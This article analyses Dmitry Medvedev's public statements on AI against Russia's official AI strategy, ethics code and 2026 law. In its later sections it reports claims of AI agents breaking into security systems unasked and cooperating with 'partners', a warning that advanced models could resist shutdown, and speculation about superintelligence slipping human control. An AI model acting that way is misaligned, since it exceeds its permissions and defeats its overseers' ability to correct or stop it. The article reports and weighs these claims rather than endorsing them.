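# Dmitry Medvedev's statements on AI and official Russian AI policy

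## Medvedev's position and the documents that set Russian AI policy

Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012 and prime minister from 2012 until January 2020. He has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence since at least 2021, and in 2026 he did so often, both at official meetings and in his own posts and articles. Over the same years, the Russian state set out its AI policy in a national strategy, a voluntary code of ethics and, since July 2026, a law. Russia's official position on AI consists of its decrees and laws, the president's speeches and what its diplomats say under instruction. Medvedev's remarks can repeat that position, go further than it or contradict it, and readers who don't know the documents can't tell which and may easily mistake a former president's words for official policy.

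Medvedev is deputy chairman of the Russian Security Council, which advises on national security and is chaired by the president. He also chairs United Russia, the ruling party, and the board of trustees of the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology companies at an innovation centre on the edge of Moscow. None of these posts lets him issue a rule on AI. The Security Council post comes closest because it lets him help advise President Vladimir Putin, who makes the decisions. United Russia held the majority in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, when it passed the AI law, but the bill came from the government. A separate presidential commission, which Putin created in February 2026, coordinates AI policy across the state. According to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, it is meant to bring together federal authorities, the Bank of Russia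 and the regions. Medvedev had more formal authority over AI policy in 2019, when he was prime minister and the decree that launched the national strategy gave its instructions to his government.

### The National AI Strategy of 2019

Putin signed that decree, No. 490, on 10 October 2019. It approved the National AI Strategy, a plan of 59 numbered paragraphs that runs to 2030. The Russian text is the president's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English version, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

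Its aims, in paragraph 23, are a better quality of life for the population, national security and public order, and a competitive economy, with leading positions in the world in AI. Most of what follows is industrial policy: money for research, software, data, computing hardware, trained people and a system of regulation. The document justifies its urgency by stating that a few leading participants were building barriers to keep others out of the global market, and that Russia would fall behind economically and technologically without competitive AI of its own.

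The strategy has deadlines but no numerical targets. Its figures are estimates of the world market, such as the roughly $40 billion of AI investment it attributes to international experts. By 2024, Russian scientists were to publish substantially more on AI and be cited more often, and Russian microprocessors were to match the world's best in speed and energy efficiency. By 2030, Russian developers should be among the leaders of the world software market, and the shortage of specialists should be over. Paragraph 56 of the decree left the target values to a government action plan. Any percentage or sum cited as a target of the 2019 decree therefore comes from another document, and it is hard to show from the decree alone that the state missed a goal. The microprocessor goal is the clearest exception, since one can check parity without a numerical target.

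The strategy's text on safety is short and fairly general. Paragraph 19 lists seven principles that everyone who carries out the strategy must observe: human rights, security, transparency, technological sovereignty, close ties between research and industry, thrift, and competition between Russian companies. The security principle prohibits the use of AI to deliberately harm people or organisations, and requires that the risks of using AI be prevented and minimised. The Russian text refers to "citizens", which CSET translates as "individuals", so the original is a little narrower than the English. Transparency means that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its results. The strategy acknowledges in paragraph 8 that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret and that this is one reason for public distrust.

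Two passages on strong AI matter more than the principles for a comparison with Medvedev. The strategy uses the term for a system that can, like a person, solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt. In paragraph 9, it acknowledges that successfully building strong AI may bring harm as well as benefit, but it attributes the harm to the "social and technological changes" that accompany AI and does not mention a machine escaping human control. Paragraph 30 lists the creation of strong AI among the aims of Russian basic research. The official line in 2019 was therefore to build strong AI, with a brief acknowledgement that this could have bad effects. A Russian official goes beyond the strategy by calling for limits on such systems, but not by merely observing that they could be dangerous.

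The other passage, in paragraph 49, called for the state to create legal conditions under which AI systems could take certain decisions on their own, including in the work of government bodies. It excluded decisions that might infringe citizens' rights and lawful interests, as well as state functions that protect the security of the population and the state. This is a real limit on delegation to machines, though it appears in a list of measures for making regulation friendlier to AI. The paragraph before it contains a warning that excessive regulation could substantially slow development. Under paragraph 51, Russia should have flexible rules by 2030 that both guarantee the safety of the population and stimulate the technology. The text does not specify which goal takes priority if the two conflict.

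### The AI Code of Ethics of 2021

The measures in paragraph 49 included drafting ethical rules for how people and AI interact. The strategy also provided for an association of companies and research organisations to help carry it out. The AI Alliance, a group of large Russian companies that includes Sberbank and Yandex, took on that role and drew up the AI Code of Ethics with the government's Analytical Center and the economic development ministry. The code's first signatories joined at a forum in Moscow in October 2021, and other companies, universities and institutions have joined since.

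Signatories to the Code undertake to keep AI systems under human supervision, to a degree that depends on each system's purpose. They also agree not to delegate moral choices to a machine or treat it as responsible for the consequences, for which a person or an organisation must always answer. The Code is clearer about human control than the 2019 strategy, but it has much less force because joining is voluntary, its provisions are recommendations, and it covers only civilian systems. A statement by Medvedev that humans must stay in charge of AI would be consistent with the Code, but the Code is not evidence that the Russian state has accepted such a rule for its army.

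### The February 2024 amendment

The strategy was due for correction every three years under its paragraph 59, but the first large revision took longer. Putin announced it at an AI conference in November 2023, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He attributed the "substantial amendments" to the technology's rapid growth, and put wider research on generative AI and large language models (systems that produce text) first. He also asked the government, the AI Alliance and the Russian Academy of Sciences to work out how Russian scientists could get access to the country's supercomputers.

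Decree No. 124 is dated 15 February 2024. TASS put its length at around 40 pages of changes, compared with 14 pages for a printout of the original. One addition describes the economic shifts of 2022 and 2023, including "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", as a source of new challenges. The 2019 version had referred to dominant market players and the barriers they created. The 2024 changes attribute barriers to the deliberate policy of hostile states, which is more a political claim than a commercial one.

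The revision also updated the strategy's defined terms. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal news note, mentions new definitions of large generative models, AI models and strong AI. It also lists "dataset" as new, but the 2019 strategy already defined it. The original strategy mentioned strong AI in passing, as a research aim and a scientific problem, and the revision added it to the defined terms.

The wording that bears most directly on risk and ethics is the amended strategy's definition of "trusted" AI technologies, reproduced on a conference slide published by CNews (2025), a Russian technology news site. Trusted technologies meet security standards, and their developers have taken account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must also exclude any possibility of harm to a person, violations of basic rights and freedoms, or damage to the interests of society and the state.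 Hardly any technology could meet this last requirement if it were taken literally. It is also broader than the security principle of 2019, which forbade deliberate harm and otherwise mentioned only reducing risks. But how much the definition restrains anyone depends on which systems some other rule requires to be trusted, and the 2026 law ended up without such a rule.

Carrying out the updated plan could add as much as 11.2 trillion rubles to the Russian economy, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024). This upper estimate of AI's contribution gives little indication of what the government would have to do.

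### The 2026 AI law

Until 2026, no general AI law supported the strategy. The first draft of one, from the digital development ministry, appeared on 18 March 2026 under the title "On the Principles of State Regulation of Areas of Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies". *Закон об ИИ в России*, by the law firm BGP Litigation, explains that the draft covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems in the country. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records criticism of the draft from the presidential council that reviews civil legislation.

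By late June little of that design was left. ServerNews' *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026), relying on the newspaper *Kommersant*, described a bill of 13 articles on 13 pages. It applied only to large foundation models (general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks) with more than a billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The government had removed smaller models, the regulation of AI data centres and tougher liability for the owners of AI services. It had also removed the category of "trusted" models. The stated reason was that the security service FSB and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control, already set requirements for software in critical infrastructure. The bill therefore no longer included the term that the amended strategy had tied to harm and ethics, though it kept the two terms tied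 to where a model comes from.

*Kommersant* also reported that the provisions on labelling AI-made content had been removed from the bill and those on copyright almost entirely removed, but the adopted law contains mild versions of both. According to *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, sites and programs with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia must give users the option of adding an AI label. Communist deputies tried to make labels compulsory but did not succeed. Developers may train AI on other people's works without consent if those works are public and can be analysed without technical barriers.

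Parliament passed the bill quickly. The government sent it to the Duma on 25 June, and the Duma passed it in first reading on 7 July and in second and third reading on 8 July. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 July (Kuznetsov 2026, *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*). On 26 July, the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that Putin had signed it (Goncharuk 2026, *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*), and the official legal portal published it as Federal Law No. 243-FZ the same day.

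The law on support for the development of AI technologies regulates less than its title might suggest. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law defines a large foundation model as a program with at least a billion parameters that performs many intellectual tasks at a human level and provides information, decisions or forecasts for goals that a human operator sets. That threshold is low enough that models small enough to run on a phone can meet it. The Duma's committee wanted the criterion clarified, but it did not change.

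The law centres on two legal statuses for AI models, sovereign and national. A sovereign model must be developed by a Russian company at every stage, using only domestic components, and its whole development, including training, must be technically reproducible. A national model must also have a Russian developer, but it may contain foreign components, including another large foundation model under an open licence. A Russian firm that adapts an openly licensed Chinese model could in principle seek national status for the result, but not sovereign status. Both kinds of model must answer queries and store data in data centres in Russia owned by Russian companies.

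According to RAPSI, both kinds of model must also pass a check for conformity with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". This is a standard phrase in Russian policy, and a presidential decree of November 2022 lists the values, which include patriotism, the strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The law does not specify how to test a language model against that list. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm sl.legal, notes that the government still has to approve the procedure for granting the statuses and the framework for verifying compliance. The government will also decide which sectors may use only sovereign or national models, though it needs the Bank of Russia's agreement for banking and finance. This decision could be the most consequential part of the law, because a long list of sectors would push foreign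 models out of much of the economy.

CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026) quotes the law's aims, which include the security of the person, society and the state as well as technological independence. But the summary by sl.legal mentions no limit on how capable a model may become and no required test for dangerous abilities. The law also creates no penalties of its own, and liability follows from existing legislation. Denuo calls the adopted text a framework that works mainly as an incentive to developers, which seems a fair description.

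General provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models, labelling, copyright and notices to users begin on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for sovereign or national models, systems in that sector that already use other models by that date can keep them until 1 September 2032, provided they process and store their data in Russia.

Much of the detail is still in draft. On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry published a package of secondary rules for public discussion, as CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) reported. PRIME's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) says the developer of a national model would have to control its essential characteristics independently and be free to retrain it, even in ways that change what it does. This requirement seems meant to stop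 companies from gaining the status by putting a Russian name on a foreign model they barely understand. Developers of both kinds of model would get access to state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and could request data not yet in the catalogues. The ministry promises safer AI services for citizens and businesses, but the measures PRIME describes concern control of the model and the supply of data.

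### How much each kind of statement commits the state

Decrees and laws are both binding, but on different people. The National AI Strategy directs the government and shapes the plans of state companies, but private developers can ignore most of it. The 2026 AI law puts duties on developers and the owners of large sites, though the most important of these duties depend on secondary rules that have not yet been issued. The November drafts bind nobody until the government adopts them, and much can be cut between a ministry's draft and the final text, as happened to the bill in June.

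The president's speeches and the statements diplomats make under instructions, including Russia's positions at the UN and in BRICS, are part of the official line but create no legal duties within Russia. Putin's November 2023 announcement became a decree in under three months, so his speeches can be good evidence of future policy.

The AI Code of Ethics is voluntary. It is evidence of what Russian companies and the officials who worked with them were willing to endorse in public for civilian uses of AI.

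Medvedev's remarks at the Russian Security Council deserve more weight than those he makes online, because he speaks there as an official to people who can turn a proposal into an instruction. They signal possible policy but do not decide it. The best test of a remark's significance is whether the same idea later appears in a decree, a law or a speech by Putin.

A post or article that Medvedev publishes in his own name is not binding on anyone. It can show what a senior Russian politician believes, or wants readers to think he believes. Russia's AI strategy is the better source to cite when the two agree, and it remains official policy when they conflict.

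Most of what Medvedev says reaches the public through Russian state media, often as a few sentences quoted from a longer speech. Such a report is decent evidence that he raised a subject, but much weaker evidence of how he qualified what he said. A full transcript or the original post is better evidence of his wording, but it doesn't give his statements any more authority.

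## What Medvedev has said at meetings of state bodies

### The Russian Security Council's work on AI

The Russian Security Council consists mainly of the people who run the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services, and the speakers of both houses of parliament. Its decisions take effect only when Putin approves them. Medvedev is one of the Council's permanent members, an inner group that meets much more often than the full Council. The Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2024), a notice of a video session on 13 December 2024, lists him alongside the defence and interior ministers and the heads of the FSB and the foreign intelligence service.

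Below this level, inter-agency commissions prepare the Council's business. Each brings together officials from the ministries and services that deal with one subject and drafts proposals for the Council or the president. A commission cannot impose rules on companies by itself. Medvedev is often seen working in these commissions. Associated Press photo captions in *Russia Military* (2025), from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, describe him with defence minister Andrei Belousov on 24 December 2025 at a commission on recruiting contract soldiers.

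Two days later, Putin opened a session of the permanent members with an item on AI. According to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025), he announced a discussion of "additional measures" to develop AI for national security and defence, and addressed Belousov. The measures are not public. TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025) reported that Belousov had told his ministry's board on 17 December that AI would make military operations more effective and help commanders at all levels make decisions. The item was therefore probably about expanding the armed forces' use of AI, though the members may also have discussed safeguards after the cameras left.

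This session is easy to confuse with a meeting Putin held earlier the same day on the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 and a parallel programme for the defence industry. According to TASS's *Putin holds meeting on state armament programs, defense industry development* (2025), that meeting took place in the Security Council's meeting room, and Putin named the introduction of AI as a priority there too. The OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense*, a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists press reports on the armaments meeting under the Council's session. Medvedev could have attended the Council's session as a permanent member, but Business Magazine gives no list of participants and quotes only Putin.

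The publicly visible work on AI then moved to a presidential commission in which Medvedev has no visible role. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names ten members of the commission, which Putin created in February 2026. They include Belousov and FSB director Alexander Bortnikov but not Medvedev, although the list may be partial. The commission's mandate includes analysing the "key risks and threats" of AI and coordinating measures to neutralise them, which is close to what one would expect of the Security Council. Deputy chief of staff Maxim Oreshkin and deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko chaired its second meeting on 15 July. The photo captions in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) identify ministers, a governor and company heads, but not Medvedev.

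Putin also led a Kremlin meeting on AI on 10 April 2026. Bortnikov, Belousov and digital development minister Maksut Shadayev appear in the captions of BTA's *Russia Putin* (2026). According to *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), a report by the minor outlet www1.ru that cites the Kremlin press service, Putin tied AI to national defence and demanded that Russia develop and train its foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. Three months later, the 2026 AI law created the status of sovereign model. This is a fairly clear case of a presidential demand becoming law, and there is no comparable case among Medvedev's proposals.

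Secrecy limits that comparison. The Kremlin usually publishes the date and subject of a Council session and Putin's opening remarks, but it withholds the discussion, the papers and most of the resulting instructions, especially on defence. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Medvedev has argued for limits on military AI, opposed them or kept quiet. He may have had considerable influence that left no public trace, but his seat on the Council is not evidence of it.

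### The proposals of June 2021

Medvedev's most detailed official proposals on domestic AI policy date from 8 June 2021, when he spoke at a meeting on protecting Russia's national interests in AI development. TASS's *Medvedev calls to think about possibly banning certain forms of AI* quotes several passages. ICT.Moscow's *Dmitry Medvedev proposed to formulate the position on ethical issues* (2021), a digest of a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, summarizes some further points. Neither article is a transcript, and neither links the meeting to a particular Council commission.

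Medvedev asked officials for recommendations on "the moral side" of using AI, and for a Russian position on what he called sensitive issues. These were a possible ban on certain forms of AI "if necessary", restrictions on its use in certain fields, and external control over its development. He did not propose a ban himself, and TASS's quotations give no example of a form of AI that might be banned or a field where its use might be restricted.

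According to ICT.Moscow, he also listed matters that still needed regulating: ethical standards, an obligation for developers to disclose their programs to the public, and external audit. It is unclear from the summary whether developers would have to disclose source code, technical documentation or just the existence of a program. If he meant source code, this could have been the most radical item, since publishing it would reveal companies' trade secrets. He also wanted Russia to produce its own AI technologies and sell them abroad.

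Medvedev then warned against banning too much. He said Russians were good at banning everything, and that bans did not always work as a means of control. He worried most that Russia might ban something that later proved very important for human development, and so shut itself out.

Some of these points had already appeared in official statements. The National AI Strategy warned in 2019 that excessive regulation could slow development. In December 2020 Putin told AI Journey, a Moscow conference, that AI carried dangers and that people had to handle it with care, as they did nuclear energy. A published extract from the transcript is headed "Man must control machines". Medvedev went further by mentioning bans and outside control of developers, neither of which was in the strategy.

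He was wrong, though, to say that AI ethics was "not addressed anywhere". The OECD had adopted AI principles in 2019, and in April 2021 the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, which would ban some practices, restrict high-risk uses and require checks before high-risk systems went on sale. His three sensitive issues resemble that design. He may have had it in mind, since he said at the same meeting that European countries were working "rather energetically" on common rules, according to a separate TASS report on his proposals for international forums.

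### What became of the 2021 proposals

The AI Code of Ethics clearly fits Medvedev's request for moral recommendations, and its first signatories joined less than five months after he made it. But the timing is only weak evidence of a link, and no known instruction or account by a drafter connects the Code to his meeting. The 2019 strategy had already called for ethical rules, and because so many companies had to accept the text, work on it may well have begun before June. Medvedev could still have sped up that work.

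The Code partly provides for external control. It states that the use of "strong" AI should be under state control, but Medvedev's phrase also covered the development of AI. It allows for certification of AI systems, but this is a weak control because companies can decline it. The Code also contains no duty to disclose programs to the public.

The February 2024 amendment to the strategy came closer, because its definition of trusted technologies could have supported outside checks on developers. The government dropped that category from its bill, so the idea did not become law in that form.

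Two of Medvedev's three sensitive issues, control and restricted fields, reappear in the 2026 AI law, which provides for a check on sovereign and national models and for sectors that the government may reserve for them. But Medvedev raised these issues in connection with ethics, while the law mostly deals with where a model comes from. In principle, it could allow a dangerous Russian model in a reserved sector while excluding a safer foreign one.

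The possible ban on certain forms of AI seems to have been dropped. Neither the Code nor the published descriptions of the 2024 amendment and the 2026 law include a similar ban. The law matches Medvedev's warning against over-banning much more closely, since it restricts developers very little. But the economic ministries and the companies had their own reasons to want light rules, and they were far more involved in the drafting. His 2021 proposals anticipated parts of later policy, but the public record does not establish that they caused any of it.

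At another official meeting, on federal and industry AI projects, Medvedev said that the challenges for state security multiply as more tasks pass to AI. ICT.Moscow's *Dmitry Medvedev outlined the importance of developing AI*, an undated summary, connects the remark with a planned cyber range, a practice network where information security specialists would train and develop defences. The plan is ordinary security policy and needs no new rules for AI developers.

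### The warning about biological weapons

TASS's *Medvedev sounds alarm on AI's potential in biological weapons creation* describes a meeting of a specialised inter-agency commission of the Russian Security Council, probably the one on protection against new infections, which Medvedev chairs. The article is dated 4 December without a year, but its place in TASS's numbering suggests 2024.

After the meeting Medvedev wrote on VKontakte, a Russian social network, that biotechnology offered economic and social progress but also brought dangers, including biological terrorism and "the potential creation of novel biological weapons using AI". In that quotation he described AI as a tool for making the weapons, which need not contain any software themselves, but TASS introduced it as a warning that weapons might one day "integrate" AI. Medvedev also singled out the convergence of AI with synthetic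 biology, the design and construction of new biological parts or organisms. He said it could speed up the discovery of life-saving drugs but also add to biological risks. About AI-based biological weapons he said, "Today, we cannot tell who will use them or how."

Part of the remark comes from a post in Medvedev's own name about an official meeting, and TASS attributes other parts to the meeting itself. This is decent evidence that a Council commission discussed the subject. Any decisions the commission made are not public, beyond his general call for constant work on defences against bioterrorism.

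Russian biosecurity policy matches part of the warning. The December 2020 law on biological safety lists the design and creation of pathogens through synthetic biology among the main biological threats. The Biological Weapons Convention, to which Russia is a party, bans biological weapons regardless of the tools used to make them. These rules apply to pathogens and the people who make them, but place no duty on developers of AI models that could help with the design.

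The AI documents do not clearly fill that gap. The 2019 strategy's ban on using AI to harm people deliberately would cover a bioweapon, but only as a general principle. A specific rule might require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it gives dangerous help with pathogens. The 2026 AI law, which came about a year and a half after Medvedev's warning, does not appear to require such testing. The presidential AI commission could take up the matter under its mandate on threats, but has not announced doing so. Medvedev went beyond Russian AI policy by naming a particular catastrophic misuse, but he did not propose a rule against it, at least in the words TASS quotes.

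### AI in schools and universities

On 10 November 2026 Medvedev chaired a meeting of the presidium of the presidential council for science and education, an advisory body separate from the Russian Security Council. The meeting was about AI in Russian schools and universities. His main point was that AI should enter teaching under conditions where it does not replace the educational process or block independent thinking and creative ability. This is better sourced than his other official remarks because he posted it himself on the messaging platform MAX and RIA Novosti quoted the post.

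Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, reported that Medvedev also wanted extra training for teachers, revised educational standards and teaching methods, and monitoring of how AI affects the cognitive abilities and emotional state of pupils and students. According to the news site Infox, he said that teachers were already using AI, but that its influence on tests and homework remained extremely unclear. Monitoring would therefore be the most useful of these measures if the ministries did it properly. Medvedev called for a prompt decision on rules and quality, and recalled that Putin had backed a dedicated AI model for teachers and pupils.

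The longest direct quotation comes from the radio station Govorit Moskva. Medvedev told the presidium that everyone had easily learned to get answers from AI, "or, as a well-known overseas figure says, superintelligence", and that nobody prepared a presentation by hand any more. He was joking about the vocabulary of someone he did not name, and was plainly talking about ordinary chatbots, so the remark should not be counted as a statement on superintelligence. Lenta.ru credited its account of the meeting to TASS, and much of the other coverage repeats the same few sentences, so the number of reports adds little evidence that he said them.

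Medvedev had touched on education earlier in the year, apparently at events of his party, United Russia. According to RIA Novosti, he said in June that AI might one day teach people and called this a philosophical problem, and in August he said that schools would have to teach about AI in one way or another. The November remarks deserve more weight because he made them while chairing a presidential body on education.

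The National AI Strategy treats education mostly as a way to supply specialists and as a service that AI can improve. In CSET's translation, its aims include AI modules at all levels of education, teaching that adapts to each pupil's needs, early identification of gifted children and automated assessment of knowledge. Medvedev's support for AI in teaching fits these aims. His worry about independent thought is not prominent in the strategy, and his doubts about tests are somewhat at odds with its support for automated assessment, since marks mean less when a machine may have written the answers. His views are still consistent with wider official policy, as the AI Code of Ethics had already asked developers in 2021 to foresee harm to people's cognitive development and not to build systems that cause it on purpose. Medvedev would instead give much of the work to schools and universities, and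 his request for new standards and teacher training now depends on the education ministries.

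## What Medvedev writes and says in his own name about AI's dangers

Most of Medvedev's warnings about AI come from interviews, articles, posts and public events, not official meetings. Nearly all of them date from 2026. He chaired the ruling party in the run-up to that September's Duma election, so he had reasons to comment on a subject constantly in the news. His warnings grew sharper between February and September, though not steadily, and he sounded much calmer with some audiences than others.

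### The race, February 2026

On 2 February Medvedev gave a joint interview to TASS, Reuters and WarGonzo, a Russian military blogging project. According to TASS's *Medvedev highlights Russia's push to compete in AI 'race,' create generative AI*, he said that Russia was in the AI race along with others and the most important thing was "to not lag too far behind". That aim is modest for a senior Russian official, since the National AI Strategy speaks of leading positions in the world, and Putin had told the AI Journey conference in December 2024 that Russia must become a world leader in creating AI and in the scale of its use.

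Medvedev also said that fewer countries had "more or less modern" generative AI than had nuclear weapons, which nine states possess. He named the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several European countries, and added that even their systems were not yet full-fledged. He said Russia was working on such systems and hoped to succeed. This is puzzling, because Sberbank and Yandex had offered generative models for years and Putin had praised both companies' models at the 2024 conference. Medvedev may have meant only the most advanced systems, but then it is hard to see why he included Saudi Arabia. He was comparing how many countries have each technology, and did not say that AI was as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

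In TASS's account, Medvedev mentioned danger once, saying that people could expect challenges where they did not personally take part in decisions. He did not connect this with the AI race, although a country worried about falling behind has less reason to slow down for safety. Russia's mission to the UN has warned about such a race.

### The *Expert* article, March 2026

Five and a half weeks later, the business magazine *Expert* published an article by Medvedev on new technologies and the threats they bring. The most detailed account of it is TASS's *Breakthrough innovations, new threats to humanity*, which sorts short quotations by subject and omits most of the reasoning between them.

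The digest lists AI as a threat alongside attacks on satellites, biological laboratories and drones. Medvedev had "serious doubts" that technology would keep bringing prosperity for the rest of the century. He also wrote that progress requires deals with part of "that power which eternally wills evil and eternally works good". The devil Mephistopheles introduces himself with this line in Goethe's *Faust*, and many Russians know it as the epigraph to Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*. Medvedev doesn't call for an end to AI development in any of the quotations.

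Medvedev's most conventional claim is about jobs. He wrote that widespread use of AI threatened the work of millions of people and could lead to "exponential growth in unemployment" and disrupt international chains of labour. He counted traders and financial analysts among the professions at risk, arguing that AI was as good as real crypto investors at increasing the value of a portfolio. This is weak support, because luck accounts for much of anyone's success with cryptocurrency and analysts do a lot besides picking assets. But the broader worry doesn't depend on this example, and many economists share some version of it.

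His second claim was that giving AI control of large production facilities that use critical technologies carries global risks, much greater than the threat from hackers. The digest includes no reason for this ranking. One could argue that a hacker has to break in, whereas a control system already has the access needed to cause an accident, and the same fault could appear in every plant running the same software. But hackers can also attack the AI, so it is not clear that the two risks can be ranked separately.

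Medvedev's third claim is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. He wrote that such an AI is "not at all obliged" to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, because it will owe its origin to itself and not to humans. Under these laws, which the science fiction writer introduced in the 1940s, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

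Medvedev seems to argue that AI systems will at some point design their successors, and that rules people gave to the early systems need not bind the later ones. AI safety researchers take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. A system could pass its constraints on to the systems it builds, and a system built entirely by people could fail to follow the rules they meant to give it. Asimov's stories are largely about robots that follow the laws and still behave in ways nobody wanted. Medvedev needed to show that nobody can reliably give a machine such rules, whoever builds it.

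### May to August: reassurance, then warnings

On 1 May, talking to staff of the Almazov medical research centre in St Petersburg, Medvedev sounded much less worried than in his March article. TASS's *Prominent politician says Musk's pessimism regarding AI not shared in Russia* reports that he said a doctor and an AI can both get a diagnosis wrong, but humans have the final say. He added that for the rest, one could ask Elon Musk, who was much gloomier. Medvedev was talking to doctors about a tool for doctors, so this was hardly a considered judgment on superintelligence.

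In June he returned twice to the idea that people do not understand AI. On 11 June, at a United Russia expert council on the party's programme, he said it was hard to teach AI technologies when "nobody yet knows what it is", RIA Novosti reported. On 24 June he told the plenary session of the St Petersburg International Legal Forum that humanity did not fully understand AI and that some specialists thought it never could. According to RIA Novosti, he added that lawyers were nevertheless obliged to regulate it and that legislators had to pass laws of one kind or another.

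Medvedev, a lawyer by training, makes a reasonable point, since states regulate medicines whose mechanism nobody has fully explained. They test what the medicine does. The equivalent for AI would be testing a model's behaviour before release, which he did not propose in the quoted remarks. The government sent its AI bill to the Duma the next day, and the law that followed does not require tests for dangerous abilities. His premise, at least, was close to the strategy, which also describes neural networks as hard to interpret.

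Medvedev made his sharpest factual claim on 28 August, at a meeting with participants in the Festival of New Media. He said that everyone was writing that AI was about to get out of control, and that there were already examples. According to RIA Novosti, he said that AI was joining up with its "possible partners" and creating bots to break into companies' security systems, although nobody had given it that task. He thought one could draw an apocalyptic picture of where humanity was heading from this. He then softened this, predicting that AI would bring positive surprises as well as negative ones.

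He named no model, company or date, so nobody can confidently match the remark to a particular incident. The general claim is credible because in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did get into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. His mention of partners is harder to assess. It might refer to several agents working together, which developers often set up deliberately, or to agents that began cooperating without instructions, which would be more alarming. Medvedev used the remark as proof that control was already slipping, but a case he didn't identify isn't enough evidence for that.

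### "On AI and the end of the world"

Medvedev published his longest recent comment on AI risk on 14 September. Lenta.ru reports that it was titled "On AI and the end of the world" and posted on Telegram, while other outlets quoted it from his MAX channel. Together, these reports reproduce most of the text, so its argument is easier to follow than the March article's.

The text begins with growing alarm about the uncontrolled development of AI. In the version in *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper, Medvedev asks whether such fears are real and answers that they are, noting that "smart alecks" like Musk have talked about them for a long time. In May he had dismissed Musk's pessimism. He did not explain the change, and the remark about "smart alecks" suggests that he still did not admire Musk.

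According to *Argumenty i Fakty*, Medvedev then called the people who build AI disingenuous for saying that humanity had been too hasty in using the technology. Govorit Moskva quotes him as writing that they fear neither for "us" nor for "Sapiens as a whole". He adds that they are not afraid that an AI grown insolent with its own power will destroy humanity, a prospect he calls quite hazy.

Medvedev believes a program using advanced AI to run a large plant or a transport hub could certainly cause colossal damage. Vesti reports his examples as aircraft colliding in the air and the destruction of a nuclear power station. He says people would then sue the AI's creators for billions, or simply spread their brains across the wall. He argues that this is what developers are really afraid of.

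Medvedev offered no evidence about anyone's motives, and some evidence counts against him. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would have good reason not to discuss its products' dangers in public, because plaintiffs could later use its warnings to help show that it knew of them. Yet several leading developers have warned of human extinction since at least 2023, before any accident of the kind he describes. The Vesti report ends with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, that a sufficiently advanced model could resist commands to shut down. It would be odd for a company to publicize this fear of losing control of AI if liability were its only concern. Medvedev could reply that developers hope to get lenient rules by appearing responsible. Commercial motives no doubt play a part, but they wouldn't make the warnings false.

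The nuclear example also has a legal problem, which makes an air collision a better fit for his argument. After a nuclear accident, Russia and many other countries direct claims to the plant's operator so that victims need not work out which supplier was to blame. The developer of the control software might lose its business or face prosecution, but the lawsuits would go first to the operator.

Medvedev dismisses the usual remedy, an agreement between states, and ends with a fatalistic joke. Vesti quotes him as writing that all that is left is to count on "the mercy of the victor", meaning the humanity of "our beloved man-made" clever AI. He adds that it shows no obvious emotions so far, but nobody knows what the "great superintelligence" will be like, and perhaps it will take pity on its parents.

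This ending is hard to reconcile with the middle of the post. If the realistic danger is an industrial accident, nobody would need a victor's mercy. Medvedev calls the prospect of extinction *tumannaya*, which can mean either remote or hard to see clearly. If he meant remote, he dismisses a threat and then jokes as though it had come true. If he meant hard to see clearly, the post is consistent, since he would be saying that a disaster at a plant is foreseeable while the behaviour of a superintelligence is not. He was writing to amuse as well as to warn, so it is probably a mistake to read either passage as a precise forecast.

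### Does the September post fit the March article?

Medvedev's September text agrees with his March text on the main points. The accident it describes at an AI-run plant repeats the March warning about industrial control and adds examples. Both texts leave open how a superintelligence would treat people, and none of TASS's quotations from March predicts extinction, so Medvedev was not retreating from an earlier position when he called extinction a hazy prospect in September.

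The differences are smaller. Unemployment, prominent in March, is missing from the September quotations. In March Medvedev described a superintelligence that would create itself, but in September he described one created by people. Both could be true if people build the first systems and those systems build the rest, though Medvedev never said so. The larger change is that in the September post he accuses developers of hiding their motives and corporations of greed, while the March quotations mostly describe what the technology may do.

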